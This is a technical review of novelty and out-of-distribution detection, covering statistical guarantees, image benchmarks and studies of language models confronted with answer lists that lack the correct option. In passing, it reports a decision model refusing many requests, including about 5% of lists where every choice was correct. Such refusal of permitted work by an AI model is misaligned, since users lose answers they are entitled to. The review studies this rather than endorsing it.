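Suppose that 10% of the unlabelled insects are foreign, and that 80% of the clean insects and 72.5% of the unlabelled ones score below some threshold. The familiar insects in the mixture account for 0.9 × 80% = 72 percentage points, which leaves 0.5 points for the foreign ones. Since foreign insects make up 10 points of the mixture, 5% of them score below the threshold. The detector catches the other 95% without anyone having labelled a foreign insect, but it also wrongly flags 20% of the familiar ones.

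Dividing by α magnifies errors. If the 72.5% is wrong by half a point, the estimated detection rate changes by five points. The sample size the theorem requires therefore grows roughly as 1/α². For 95% confidence that the method will catch at least 90% of foreign inputs when it aims for 95%, the formula requires about 315,000 examples in each dataset if α is 10%, and about 35 million if α is 1%. These figures are very cautious. In simulations with a target of 98%, the method caught 97.5% of foreign inputs on average with 10,000 examples in each dataset and an α of 10%. With 100 examples and an α of 1%, it caught 71%.

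The guarantee does not limit false alarms, so a useless detector can meet it by flagging nearly everything. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2022) found false alarm rates from 0.06% to 85% across six standard datasets in a longer study, *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories*. Setting α too high is safe for detection, but overestimates of one percentage point or less raised the false alarm rate by up to 25 points.

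Setting α too low can void the guarantee, and the designer cannot detect the mistake from the two datasets alone. For example, 20% of the unlabelled insects might be foreign, with half of those getting the same scores as familiar insects. The scores would look exactly as they do in the example with 10%, so the designer would choose the same threshold. The detector would then catch 95% of the foreign insects with distinct scores and 20% of the rest, or 57.5% overall. Liu and colleagues suggest setting the bound from expert knowledge, earlier data or an inspection of some of the unlabelled examples.

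### Limiting false alarms

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) convert any novelty score into a p-value in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, using only familiar data, as the nearest-neighbour detector does to set its threshold. They count how many of *n* familiar calibration examples look at least as unusual as the new input, add one, and divide by *n* + 1. Flagging every input with a p-value of 5% or less wrongly flags at most 5% of familiar inputs on average.

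A low false alarm rate can still produce mostly false alarms. If a bank checks 1,000 transactions of which 10 are fraudulent, a 5% false alarm rate means about 50 wrong flags. Even if the bank catches every fraud, about 83% of its flags are wrong. Bates and colleagues therefore also control the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged inputs that are familiar.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure makes the threshold stricter when few inputs look suspicious. For a bank to flag ten of 1,000 transactions with a permitted false discovery rate of 10%, the tenth-smallest p-value must be at most 10 × 0.1/1,000 = 0.001. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of calibration examples, so the bank needs at least 999.

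All the p-values depend on the same calibration examples, so an unlucky set affects all of them. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still works despite this dependence. But Fisher's test, a common way to check whether a batch contains any outliers, can raise too many false alarms. With three times as many test inputs as calibration examples, its false alarm rate approaches 20.5% instead of the intended 5%.

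Even the valid guarantees are averages over many possible calibration sets, and a bank usually has only one. With 100 calibration examples and a nominal false alarm rate of 10%, the true rate exceeds 15% for about one calibration set in 18. Bates and colleagues offer a stricter guarantee that holds for the bank's own set with a chosen confidence, such as 90%. With 1,000 calibration examples, their adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038, so the detector catches fewer outliers.

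Neither version limits how many outliers the detector misses. Random scores would also give valid p-values, and at a 5% threshold they would catch only about 5% of outliers.

### Changing sources and particular inputs

The Good-Turing estimate and the joker method assume that new classes will keep appearing as they did in the sample. If the biologist caught her 50 insects in winter and 30% of spring insects belong to new species, her estimate stays at 6% until she has identified enough spring insects to change it. Until then, her sets without the joker will be wrong more often than she intended.

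She might have noticed a change from the order of her catch. If all three one-off insects were among the last ten she caught, new species were probably appearing more often, because a random order would produce this pattern only 0.6% of the time. But the Good-Turing estimate ignores order. Xie and colleagues leave the extension to changing sources for future work.

Liu and colleagues' method still works if the share of foreign inputs changes after the designer sets the threshold, as long as the kinds of foreign input stay the same. It does not protect against new kinds that look more familiar, and Liu and colleagues say it is unsuitable where an adversary chooses the inputs. Conformal p-values require no assumption about the outliers, but they require familiar inputs to stay the same. A new camera, for example, could make ordinary insects look unusual and raise the false alarm rate.

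Even with a stable source, the 6% applies to the next insect only before anyone has looked at it. The chance is much lower for an insect that closely resembles species A and may be much higher for one with an unfamiliar wing pattern. Coverage is also an average. If 90% of photographs show common species, a method that always includes the right answer for those and never for the rest has 90% coverage. In simulations by Xie and colleagues, ordinary sets did badly on labels that had appeared at most once, and adding the joker improved coverage for both rare and common labels. But the theorem guarantees only average coverage, and Xie and colleagues note that no method can guarantee coverage for every possible input without stronger assumptions or unlimited data.

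## Experiments on image classifiers

To test a detector, researchers train a classifier on one set of classes, then give it new images from those classes and images from classes left out of training. They use AUROC or FPR@95 to measure how well a novelty score separates the two groups.

Benchmarks such as OpenOOD v1.5 fix the datasets so that results from different papers are comparable. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) describes the ImageNet version, in which the known classes are the 1,000 in the standard collection. The two near test sets are SSB-hard, which has 49,000 images from other classes in a larger ImageNet collection, and NINCO, which has about 5,900 images that people checked individually to exclude any showing a known class. The far sets contain plants from the iNaturalist collection, surface textures and a varied collection called OpenImage-O. Researchers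 can use a separate set of foreign images to adjust a method's settings.

Smaller tests use CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of tiny photographs in 10 and 100 classes. Each is a near set for the other, and the far sets include handwritten digits and house numbers.

### Two early findings

Generative models can assign a higher likelihood to unfamiliar images than to images like those they were trained on, contrary to what many researchers once expected. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10. They expressed the likelihood of an image as the number of bits needed to encode each of its values, with fewer bits meaning a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 photographs took 3.46 bits per value on average, and images of house numbers took 2.39. An image of this size has 3,072 values, so the gap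 adds up to about 3,300 bits. The model therefore gave a typical house number image a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph.

A model trained on pictures of clothing likewise assigned handwritten digits a higher likelihood than clothing. Two other kinds of generative model made the same errors, and stopping Glow's training early did not help. A model trained on house numbers did not assign CIFAR-10 photographs a higher likelihood than house numbers, so the effect ran in only one direction.

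Newer methods can separate this pair of datasets but not harder ones. The diffusion-based detector in *Geometry over Density* has an AUROC of 0.951 at telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 and averages 0.937 over twelve pairs. But its AUROC is 0.547 for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the pair closest in content. Li and colleagues also tested a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, scoring images by how badly the model predicted the noise added to them. It did fairly well on iNaturalist but failed on textures, which it could often reconstruct accurately despite never having trained on them.

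In *Open-Set Recognition: A Good Closed-Set Classifier Is All You Need?* (2022), Vaze and colleagues reported that ordinary classifiers that are more accurate on known classes also tend to be better at rejecting unseen ones. Li and colleagues later compared 54 ImageNet models and found a nearly linear relationship between accuracy and AUROC among the weaker ones. Above about 75% accuracy, models with similar accuracy differed more in how well they detected unseen classes, and pretraining data mattered more. Accuracy is therefore less useful for choosing among good classifiers.

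### Recent results on near and far sets

The table gives the FPR@95, the share of foreign images accepted as familiar, from two papers. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compares a dozen detectors on Swin-T, a fairly small network, and proposes the Vendi score, which is based on a measure of diversity. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tests 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a much stronger network.

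| Test set | Swin-T, largest softmax probability | Swin-T, Vendi score | EVA02-L, best of 21 detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard (near) | 80.9% | 70.0% | 33.1% |
| NINCO (near) | 61.2% | 41.9% | 16.9% |
| iNaturalist (far) | 37.3% | 15.2% | 1.2% |
| Textures (far) | 60.9% | 42.9% | 21.2% |
| OpenImage-O (far) | 49.3% | 25.7% | 5.8% |

The Vendi score accepts an average of 56% of near images and 28% of far ones, while the averages for EVA02-L are 25% and 9%. The EVA02-L figures are somewhat optimistic because they use the best detector for each test set, and someone installing a single detector would not know which to choose. The choice matters a great deal, since ASH, one of the methods tested on Swin-T, accepted about 95% of the foreign images, as random scores would.

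Textures count as a far set, but the Vendi score and the best EVA02-L detector both do slightly worse on them than on NINCO. This may be partly because the standard far sets contain some images of known classes, which a detector is right to accept. Which set is harder can also depend on the kind of model. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports that a detector based on CLIP, a model that compares images with captions, accepts 18% of textures but 61% of NINCO images.

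Wan and colleagues report results for a version of the benchmark with 200 ImageNet classes, where no method is best on both near and far sets. Their method, which trains on outliers, is the best on near sets, with an FPR@95 of about 51%, compared with 55% for the largest softmax probability. On far sets its FPR@95 is 33%, and a method that rescales features during training and uses no outliers does better, at 25%.

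On CIFAR-100, ordinary outlier exposure reverses the usual order, accepting fewer near images (31%) than far ones (55%). This is probably because the training outliers came from Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs that also supplies one of the near sets, although the classes do not overlap. Detection would then depend more on how closely an image resembles those outliers than on how far it is from the known classes.

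### A test built from labelling mistakes

Most benchmarks take their foreign images from other sources, so a detector may respond to differences in style instead of content. Rozumnyi and colleagues avoided this by looking for foreign images within ImageNet. An earlier project had rechecked the 50,000 images used to evaluate ImageNet classifiers and left 2,597 of them without any of the 1,000 labels. Annotators compared each of these with the most similar known classes, searched for its source online and read a description written by GPT-5.4, a language model that can process images. They kept 655 images that they could confidently assign to a specific class outside the list. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish that ImageNet had labelled an electric ray.

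EVA02-L accepted 65% of these images with its best detector, nearly four times its rate on NINCO. The best result among eight classifiers of this kind was 64.4%. The set is small, but the sampling error is below four percentage points, which is too small to explain the gap.

These figures probably overstate how difficult unseen classes are in general. The people who built ImageNet had already mistaken every image in the set for a known class, so these images are unusually deceptive. The figures still show that good results on the standard near sets don't carry over to closer lookalikes.

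### Detection with the answers supplied

A detector can fail because its score is badly designed or because the network's features don't contain the necessary information. To separate these causes, Li and colleagues built an "oracle", a detector trained on examples of the kind of images it must detect. Using the features of four ImageNet networks, they fitted a linear classifier to separate familiar images from one foreign dataset at a time, then tested it on new images from the same two sources. They argue that where the oracle still confuses the two, no score based on those features could do better.

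Even the oracle could not cleanly separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from other classes in the larger ImageNet collection. A more flexible oracle might do better, since a linear classifier can only draw a flat boundary, but the gain was small in a similar comparison that Lee and Kang ran on 11 ImageNet networks. Replacing the linear classifier with a small neural network raised the average AUROC from 0.989 to 0.991. A greater concern is that an oracle can also tell two datasets apart by differences in photographic style. If it does, the features contain even less information about the unseen classes than its results suggest.

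Li and colleagues then examined the errors that a better score could remove. Mahalanobis distance uses every direction in feature space, although only a few help with any particular foreign dataset. They compressed the features to between 32 and 256 dimensions, choosing the number that worked best on the foreign images. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, and for the two vision transformers, a newer type of network, it closed almost all of the gap with the oracle. But the dimensions that helped with ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and iNaturalist, so a designer who doesn't know what will turn up can't tell which dimensions to keep.

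Choosing different dimensions doesn't help when the features lack the information needed to separate a new class from the known ones. The network whose features did not separate dogs from cats was about 95% accurate on its own classes (airplanes, cats and trucks), yet Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.537 at detecting dogs. Scores based on a network's confidence can fail in the same way. Another small network, trained only on cars and trucks, classified dogs as trucks with as much confidence as it classified real trucks.

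Larger networks with many more classes do better than this, but still not well. For the 14 ImageNet models, the largest softmax probability had an average FPR@95 of 66.5% over three foreign datasets, and the other scores based on the logits gave similar results. Adding the Mahalanobis score to the softmax score improved detection of textures for some models, but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD.

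Li and colleagues found similar failures in BART, a text classifier that labels whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It accepted about 95% of examples based on image captions, the same rate as for familiar text. But those examples fall into the same three categories, so many designers would want the model to accept them.

### The costs and benefits of training on outliers

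Li and colleagues found that accuracy fell by more than 10% after outlier exposure. They compared a network trained normally on CIFAR-10 with one trained with outliers added. They tested both on the known classes under covariate shift, using photographs from two other collections and copies of CIFAR-10 with 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, snow and noise.

Standard benchmark tables would hardly show this drawback. In Wan and colleagues' results, outlier exposure lowers accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images only from 95.1% to 94.6%. A designer who saw only that figure would conclude that the improvement in detection had almost no drawback.

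The main alternative, an extra class for "anything else", worked in the experiment by Li and colleagues only for objects similar to the outliers used in training. Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues got more encouraging results with object detectors in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026). Object detectors mark the position of each known object in a photograph and treat the rest as background, so an unfamiliar obstacle may never receive a novelty score. The researchers used an image generator to paint household items and animals into street scenes, labelled these as an extra class and retrained the detector. It then found 85% of the real obstacles in photographs of roads. A detector without the extra class found 26%, even though every object it marked counted as a find.

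The results were less impressive on photographs from the web, which included unusual viewpoints and crowded scenes such as a flock of sheep. With the extra class, the detector found 57% of the unfamiliar objects, compared with 61% without it, but its false detections fell from 6,772 to 1,222. This fits the view that outliers help most when later scenes resemble the training scenes. But the resemblance can be fairly loose, since artificial objects were enough to help the detector find real ones.

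Van den Bergh and colleagues found that the extra class also performs better than outlier exposure in large tests. On small CIFAR tests, every method trained on outliers beat ordinary training, by up to 5.9 points on a measure that combines classification and rejection. On their hardest ImageNet test, where the outliers resembled the known classes, outlier exposure did worse than ordinary training with most scores, while combining the extra class with a suitable score produced a gain of 8.3 points. They conclude that results from small tests cannot be used to predict how methods trained on outliers will perform on a larger scale.

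### Larger models and more varied pretraining

The most promising remedy for all these failures is to pretrain the network on more varied data. A network that has learned to distinguish many kinds of things has more features that might separate an unseen class from the known ones. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this helps. With the largest softmax probability as the score, a small network trained only on ImageNet accepted 83% of ImageNet-OOD images and 71% of textures as known. ViT-G/14, a much larger network pretrained on 142 million images with a method called DINOv2, accepted 56% of the ImageNet-OOD images and 48% of the textures.

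The improvement is slow on difficult images. On the test set that Rozumnyi and colleagues built from ImageNet's labelling mistakes, the best detector for ResNet-50, a network with 26 million parameters, accepted 80% of the foreign images. The best detector for DINOv3-7B, which has 6.7 billion parameters and was pretrained on about 1.7 billion images, still accepted 64%.

Even with features from ViT-G/14, the largest model in the oracle test, the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was more than 5% (an AUROC below 0.95), and the best practical score did considerably worse. The error that Li and colleagues call irreducible is so only for this network's features, and their results show it falling as models grow. The gap between the oracle and the practical scores is the larger problem, because closing it requires knowing which features to use. More pretraining adds useful features but does not identify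 the ones that matter for an unseen class.

### Whether a class is still unseen

Pretraining may help partly because some networks have already trained on the "unseen" classes. ImageNet-OOD consists of classes from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection often used for pretraining. Among the 54 models that Li and colleagues compared, AUROC jumped for the best ones pretrained on this collection, while accuracy on the known classes hardly changed. EVA02-L has the same advantage on SSB-hard, which takes its unseen classes from a version of ImageNet-21K. Its FPR@95 of 33% is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle a class that is new to it.

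Van den Bergh and colleagues trained every network from scratch to prevent this leakage, so the unseen classes were absent from training. However, their networks also lacked the broad pretraining that many designers now rely on. A test without leakage is much harder to arrange for a model pretrained on much of the web, because an experimenter would have to show that the training data contained no pictures of the unseen classes.

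An experiment by Rozumnyi and colleagues suggests that such models already recognize many of the classes that benchmarks call unseen. They tested eight models that, like CLIP, match images with text, and changed only the list of negative labels, the words for things outside the known classes:

| Negative labels | Average FPR@95 over eight models |
|---|---|
| None (best ordinary score for each model) | 78% |
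| 5,000 words from a dictionary-like database | 75% |
| About 19,600 close relatives of known classes, suggested by a language model | 59% |
| The correct names of the foreign classes | 14% |

The best model accepted only 6% of the foreign images when given the correct names, compared with 51% at best without them. These models can therefore tell a Denison barb from an electric ray once someone supplies both names. Random words help little because they rarely include the close relative shown in the image. A designer can ask a language model for likely relatives, but cannot supply the name of something nobody has thought of.

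A class can therefore be missing from the list of permitted answers or from all of the model's training data. The woman who heard an animal in her garden had the first kind of gap, since she already knew what a fox was when it occurred to her that one might be there. Benchmarks still provide evidence about this kind of gap in a web-trained model, because a classifier limited to 1,000 labels can mislabel a fish even if it was trained on pictures of that species. They provide very little evidence about the second kind, where no photograph or caption in the training data showed or described the object.

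### Unknowns that the experimenter chose

Even when a network has never encountered the test classes, the experimenter has, and can use them to improve the detector. Lee and Kang measured how much this can inflate results. They fitted detectors on familiar images and half of a foreign dataset, then tested them on the other half, which is the usual check against memorizing individual images. For comparison, they fitted the same detectors on the benchmark's other foreign datasets and tested them on the same images. The figures are average AUROCs:

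| Detector | ImageNet, same foreign source | ImageNet, new foreign source | CIFAR-100, same foreign source | CIFAR-100, new foreign source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score that uses no foreign images | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| Linear fit to 13 summary measures | 0.921 | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.804 |
| Linear fit to all features | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.945 | 0.747 |

On ImageNet, about three quarters of the apparent gain from fitting the detector to all the features disappears when the foreign images come from a new source. On CIFAR-100, the same detector looks excellent in the usual test, but on a new source it does worse than the score that used no foreign images.

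Lee and Kang traced much of the inflation to detectors learning which known classes a foreign dataset lies near. If the foreign images are all striped textures, a detector might learn to flag anything that looks slightly like a zebra, which would not help it notice an unfamiliar fish. To test this, they gave a detector the distances from each image to all the known classes. When the distances were listed in class order, the inflation was 8.3 points on ImageNet and 16.8 on CIFAR-100. When they sorted the distances by size, which hides the class each one belongs to, the inflation fell to 3.1 and 6.8 points.

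The common practice of choosing a single setting on the benchmark's separate validation set did not measurably inflate results, so the experiment does not undermine published results that involve only this kind of tuning. But the "new" sources in this experiment are also datasets that benchmark designers selected. Holding one of them back shows whether a detector has specialized in the others, but it doesn't show how the detector would handle unfamiliar inputs in real use.

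Benchmark designers also have to confirm that every foreign image is foreign, which limits the kinds of unknown they can include. Of the 2,597 unlabelled ImageNet images, Rozumnyi and colleagues left out 980 because the annotators could not settle on an answer. Some were damaged or showed no clear object, and would have made the test unreliable. Others showed objects that trained annotators could not identify even with a search engine and a language model. Those objects are probably the closest thing in the collection to a real unknown, but the benchmark does not test detectors on them.

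## Language models offered a "none of the above" answer

Unlike an image classifier with a fixed set of labels, a language model can reply in words, so it could reject a list of options that are all wrong. To test whether models do this, researchers delete the correct option from a multiple-choice question.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *When No Answer Is Correct*, give the example of a news report about the history of Christmas decorations. After the deletion, a model that has to identify the video's genre can choose only a documentary on holiday recipes, a travel video about Christmas markets or a tutorial on making ornaments. Wang and colleagues tested three conditions:

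- *Listed*: "None of the above" is one of the options.
- *Permitted*: It is not an option, but the instructions tell the model to reply "none of the above" if no option is correct.
- *Unprompted*: The instructions ask only for the letter of an answer.

People who write an incomplete list seldom know that it is incomplete, so the unprompted condition is the closest to ordinary use.

### Questions about videos

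Wang and colleagues used two standard sets of video questions, VideoMME and EgoSchema. The table shows how often some of the models answered correctly when the right option was present, and how often they rejected all the options when it was missing:

| Model and question set | Correct answers, option present | Rejections, listed | Rejections, permitted | Rejections, unprompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
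| Gemini 2.5 Pro, EgoSchema | 72.0% | 60.6% | 52.6% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4o, EgoSchema | 65.6% | 31.0% | 28.0% | 1.0% |
| InternVL3, EgoSchema | 79.2% | 9.6% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, VideoMME | 68.9% | 33.9% | 43.6% | 2.4% |
| MiMo-VL, VideoMME | 64.3% | 40.9% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-VL, VideoMME | 67.0% | 17.4% | 16.2% | 0.7% |

No model rejected more than 2.4% of the lists unprompted. InternVL3 was the most accurate model on EgoSchema, yet it rejected fewer than 10% of the lists even when offered "none of the above".

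VideoMME questions have four options, so random guessing would select "none of the above" 25% of the time when it is one of them. Eight of the eleven models selected it less often than that. The option's position made some difference, but Qwen3-VL's rate stayed between 18% and 30% in every position. Unlike the cat-dog classifier, these models could answer "none of the above", but they usually gave it almost no probability. They were about as confident in a wrong option as in the answers they gave when the correct option was available.

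Models did worse when the wrong options resembled the deleted answer. Qwen3-VL chose "none of the above" only 2.3% of the time on questions that required reasoning about the order of events. Wang and colleagues measured similarity in meaning and found that the wrong options in these questions were closer to the deleted answer than those in other questions. Image detectors have the same difficulty with near-OOD inputs, which resemble their training data.

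Showing a model more of the video made it better at ordinary questions but worse at noticing a missing answer. With 8 frames, a model called Gemma3-12B rejected 30.9% of the lists in the listed condition and 24.5% in the permitted one. With 32 frames, the rates were 25.4% and 11.8%. To test whether the longer input caused the drop, Wang and colleagues added eight copies of the last frame to the original eight, and the rates hardly changed. Adding eight new frames instead lowered the permitted rate to 18.4%. Wang and colleagues suggest that richer visual detail strengthens the match between the video and the wrong options, which is plausible, though the experiment doesn't test it directly.

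Instructing Qwen3-VL to reason step by step, analyzing the video and checking every option before answering, raised its rejection rate from 17.4% to 48.2% in the listed condition and from 16.2% to 49.9% in the permitted one. In the unprompted condition, the rate rose only from 0.7% to 4.4%. The new instructions for the listed condition also included a reminder to choose "none of the above" if nothing else fitted, which may explain part of the gain there. The permitted condition had already included such a reminder, so the reasoning itself probably produced most of the increase in that condition. But accuracy on ordinary questions fell by 3 points, and the average reply in the listed condition grew from about 8 tokens (words or parts of words) to more than 1,000.

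### Written exam questions

In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 28 language models on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. Average accuracy fell from 73.8% on the original questions to 35.0% when "none of the above" replaced the correct answer. Accuracy was 67.4% when it replaced a wrong answer, so the phrase itself caused only a small part of the drop.

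Deleting the right answer can still leave an acceptable option. For example, one question asks for the name of an unborn vertebrate that has developed the basic structure of its kind. Without "a fetus", a reasonable person might choose "an embryo". Tam and colleagues used GPT-4o to remove such questions, but its decisions matched human ones on only 72% of a sample, so some unsuitable questions probably remained.

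Accuracy fell least in mathematics and most in subjects such as business ethics. Tam and colleagues suggest that a model can solve a mathematics problem first and then look for its answer on the list, whereas in ethics it has to compare the options with one another. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) proposes that models may answer multiple-choice questions in general by comparing options this way. If so, a model will pick the next best option when the best is deleted, because this method, like softmax, cannot show that every option is bad.

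Students also score lower when "none of the above" is the right answer. In an education study that Tam and colleagues cite, average scores fell from 61% to 42%. That is a drop of about a third, compared with more than half for the models, although the two groups answered different questions.

Training on questions of this kind helps, but it also introduces errors. Tam and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to prefer correct replies to incorrect ones on a mixture of ordinary and altered questions. Its accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% when "none of the above" was right, but fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when that option was wrong. The model had partly learned to choose the option more often, much as a detector catches more unfamiliar inputs if its designer lowers the threshold. But the average of the two figures still rose by about 10 points, so the training did more than make the model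 choose that option more often.

### How plausible the wrong options are

Munot (2026), in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, tested three "decision models", which return a probability for each choice on a list instead of writing text. They were Jev, Liquid d1 and GPT-6 Luna Decisions. In each of the following tests, "none of the above" was the only correct choice:

| The other choices | Share of lists for which the models chose "none of the above" |
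|---|---|
| Random tools or text passages, unrelated to the question | 93–100% |
| Passages supplied with the question that do not support its answer | 79–88% |
| Articles of a human rights convention, none of them violated in the case | 7–37% |

Decision models can therefore reject a list reliably when nothing on it is relevant. The legal result is harder to interpret, because choosing "none of the above" requires a model to reach the verdict that no violation took place. A model that picks an article may have judged the case differently from the court. The first two rows better measure how much plausible wrong options matter.

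When Munot left out "none of the above", Jev and Liquid d1 still chose something from every list. GPT-6 Luna Decisions can decline a request, and it refused 14,420 of 31,435 lists of random choices. Some of those lists included a "none of the above" choice, so its refusal rate for lists without one is somewhere between 21% and 67%. Even 21% is far above the unprompted rates for video models.

The model seems to refuse because the list has no suitable answer. When Munot changed a refused request in several ways, the model answered if the list included either a suitable passage or "none of the above". But Munot tested only one request this way, and the refusals come with no explanation. The model also refused about 5% of lists in which every choice was correct.

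### Results for newer models

The best language models now reject most lists of answers that contain no correct option if the instructions mention that this can happen, but they still fail to reject a substantial minority.

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the right answers in questions from MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this new option was correct for 68 questions. On these, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell from 81% to 43%. Accuracy fell least for two reasoning models, which produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer. DeepSeek-R1 dropped from 93% to 84% and o3-mini from 96% to 79%.

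Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasoned through a case would do equally well on both versions. This standard is too strict, because on the altered question even a doctor who knows the best treatment must also decide that none of the listed alternatives is acceptable. Exams often include alternatives that are nearly right.

Afrasyab (2026) repeated the test with later models in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*. Each question omitted the right answer but listed a "none" option, and the instructions mentioned that the right answer might be missing. On 300 MedQA questions, Claude Opus 4.8 still chose a wrong treatment or diagnosis 16% of the time, GPT-5.5 14%, Grok 4.3 9% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 8%. On a second medical benchmark, the rates were between 25% and 41%.

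Some of these errors may occur because the model can't solve the original question. To exclude such cases, Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, counted only questions that a model had answered correctly in all three attempts. They took mathematics questions with ten options, deleted the correct one and told the models to reply "ABSTAIN" if no option was right. Models lost one point for a wrong choice and none for abstaining. GPT-5 still chose a wrong option for 10% of the questions it had solved, Claude Sonnet 5 for 19% and Gemini 3.0 Flash for 9%. On a smaller set of questions from many subjects, GPT-5-mini did so for 42%.

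Kim and Jung also found that some apparent errors were correct answers. One question asked for the ratio of 15 toucans to 60 parrots. Kim and Jung had deleted the official answer, 1:4, but 15:60 was still an option. Of the 1,237 questions, they removed 72 that still had an acceptable option and 47 whose official answer was wrong. This lowered GPT-5's error rate on solved questions from 13.5% to 10.2%.

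*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) compares eleven models. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the fewest false answers on every benchmark. When the correct answer was missing, it still gave a false answer for 17% of questions on a reading test, 31% on a harder version of MMLU and 54% on a medical test with images.

All of these models except the specialized GPT-6 Luna Decisions are smaller or older than the strongest ones available in late 2026. Kim and Jung also ran GPT-5 on a low reasoning setting, which may have worsened its results.

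### Questions that nobody could answer

A question can also lack the information needed to answer it. For example, nobody can calculate a dog's dose of medicine from the amount per kilogram without knowing the dog's weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some lacked information, while others had false premises, unknown answers or answers that depend on personal opinion. A reply counted as an abstention if it admitted ignorance, expressed uncertainty or pointed out the problem.

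Larger models did barely better than small ones. Kirichenko and colleagues found that two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. Letting one of them reason for longer raised its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention rate stayed flat or fell. The models often invented the missing facts. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that training rewards definite answers too strongly.

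This seems to conflict with the benefits of reasoning in the video and medical tests, but the difference is probably due to the tasks. A model that reasons well can work out the right answer and recognize that it isn't listed, but an incomplete question has no answer to work out, and further reasoning gives the model more opportunity to fill the gap with an assumption. The instructions also differed, since the video models were explicitly told to check each option and reject them all if necessary. A prompt describing when to abstain also improved results on AbstentionBench.

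The measured rate of abstention in free-text replies depends on who grades them. Afrasyab deleted the second half of the last user message in 50 medical conversations and checked whether models noticed that information was missing. GPT-5.5 graded 14% of its own replies as overconfident, while models from three other companies put the figure at 30%. Clinicians were often stricter than the models. In a sample of 50 replies from all the models, two independent clinicians found 52% and 70% suitably cautious, while the four model graders approved between 66% and 84%.

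### Failing to notice or following instructions

A model that picks a wrong option may have failed to detect that the right one was missing, or it may have detected this and followed the instruction to choose anyway. Researchers can partly separate these explanations by changing the instructions but not the question.

Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024), in *Wait, that's not an option*, gave models simple addition problems with two wrong answers and told them to "respond solely with A or B". A model passed if it pointed out that neither option was correct or gave the correct sum. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 0.1% of the time, but 99% of the time when the instructions added that the answer might not be among the options. It could evidently tell that both options were wrong, and had failed earlier because it was following the instruction to choose one.

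GPT-4o passed less than 1% of the time even with the warning, although it answered every problem correctly when the right sum was listed. It could very likely tell that both sums were wrong. Góral and colleagues also replaced the numbers with unrelated nouns such as "chair" and "apple", and two smaller models, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, consistently chose one of the nouns. Models were more likely to object when the prompt didn't demand a single letter. These results are strong evidence of obedience, which is not necessarily a fault, since a user who asks for only A or B may want exactly that.

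Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, often made the problem worse. Qwen2-Math-7B passed 99% of the addition tests before such training, while the version trained as an assistant passed 16%. DeepSeekMath-7B's pass rate fell from 92% to 12% after instruction tuning, then rose to 100% after further training on human preferences. Untuned models are less likely to follow instructions in general, so they may have scored well partly because they ignored the required format rather than because they had better judgment.

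People also sometimes choose an answer when none of the options is correct. Góral and colleagues gave 50 volunteers 27 ordinary questions and three with no correct option. The volunteers identified an average of 2.02 of the three, and 14 people identified none, so at least 29 must have identified all three. Most participants either caught every faulty question or missed every one, which would make sense if they differed mainly in whether they thought they were allowed to object.

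When a model is allowed to abstain, the wording of the instruction affects how often it chooses a wrong option. In Kim and Jung's study, when the instructions only explained the scoring, Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong option for 31% of the problems it had solved. Telling it to abstain if it was unsure did not help (32.5%), but telling it to abstain if none of the choices was correct reduced the rate to 9%. A model that has worked out the right answer has no reason to be unsure, so an instruction about uncertainty does not clearly apply when that answer is missing from the options.

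Changing the penalty for a wrong choice from half a point to two points had little effect, but the models may still have taken the penalty into account. A correct choice earned 4 points, so choosing an option gains points on average if its chance of being right is above 20% with a one-point penalty, or above 33% with a two-point penalty. A model that is nearly certain that an option is right or wrong should act the same in both cases.

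When a model can produce the correct answer and is explicitly allowed to reject every option, obedience is a poor explanation for its remaining errors. These may come from failing to check the options carefully or from accepting a near match. The video results also suggest that models often fail to detect that the correct answer is missing. Even when "none of the above" was listed, most of the models still chose wrong options with high confidence, and they did so more often when those options were more plausible.

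When the correct answer was missing in the video tests, the odds of a model choosing "none of the above" were 2.7 to 5.5 times higher on questions it had originally answered correctly. The association was still weak, and models usually chose a wrong option even on those questions.

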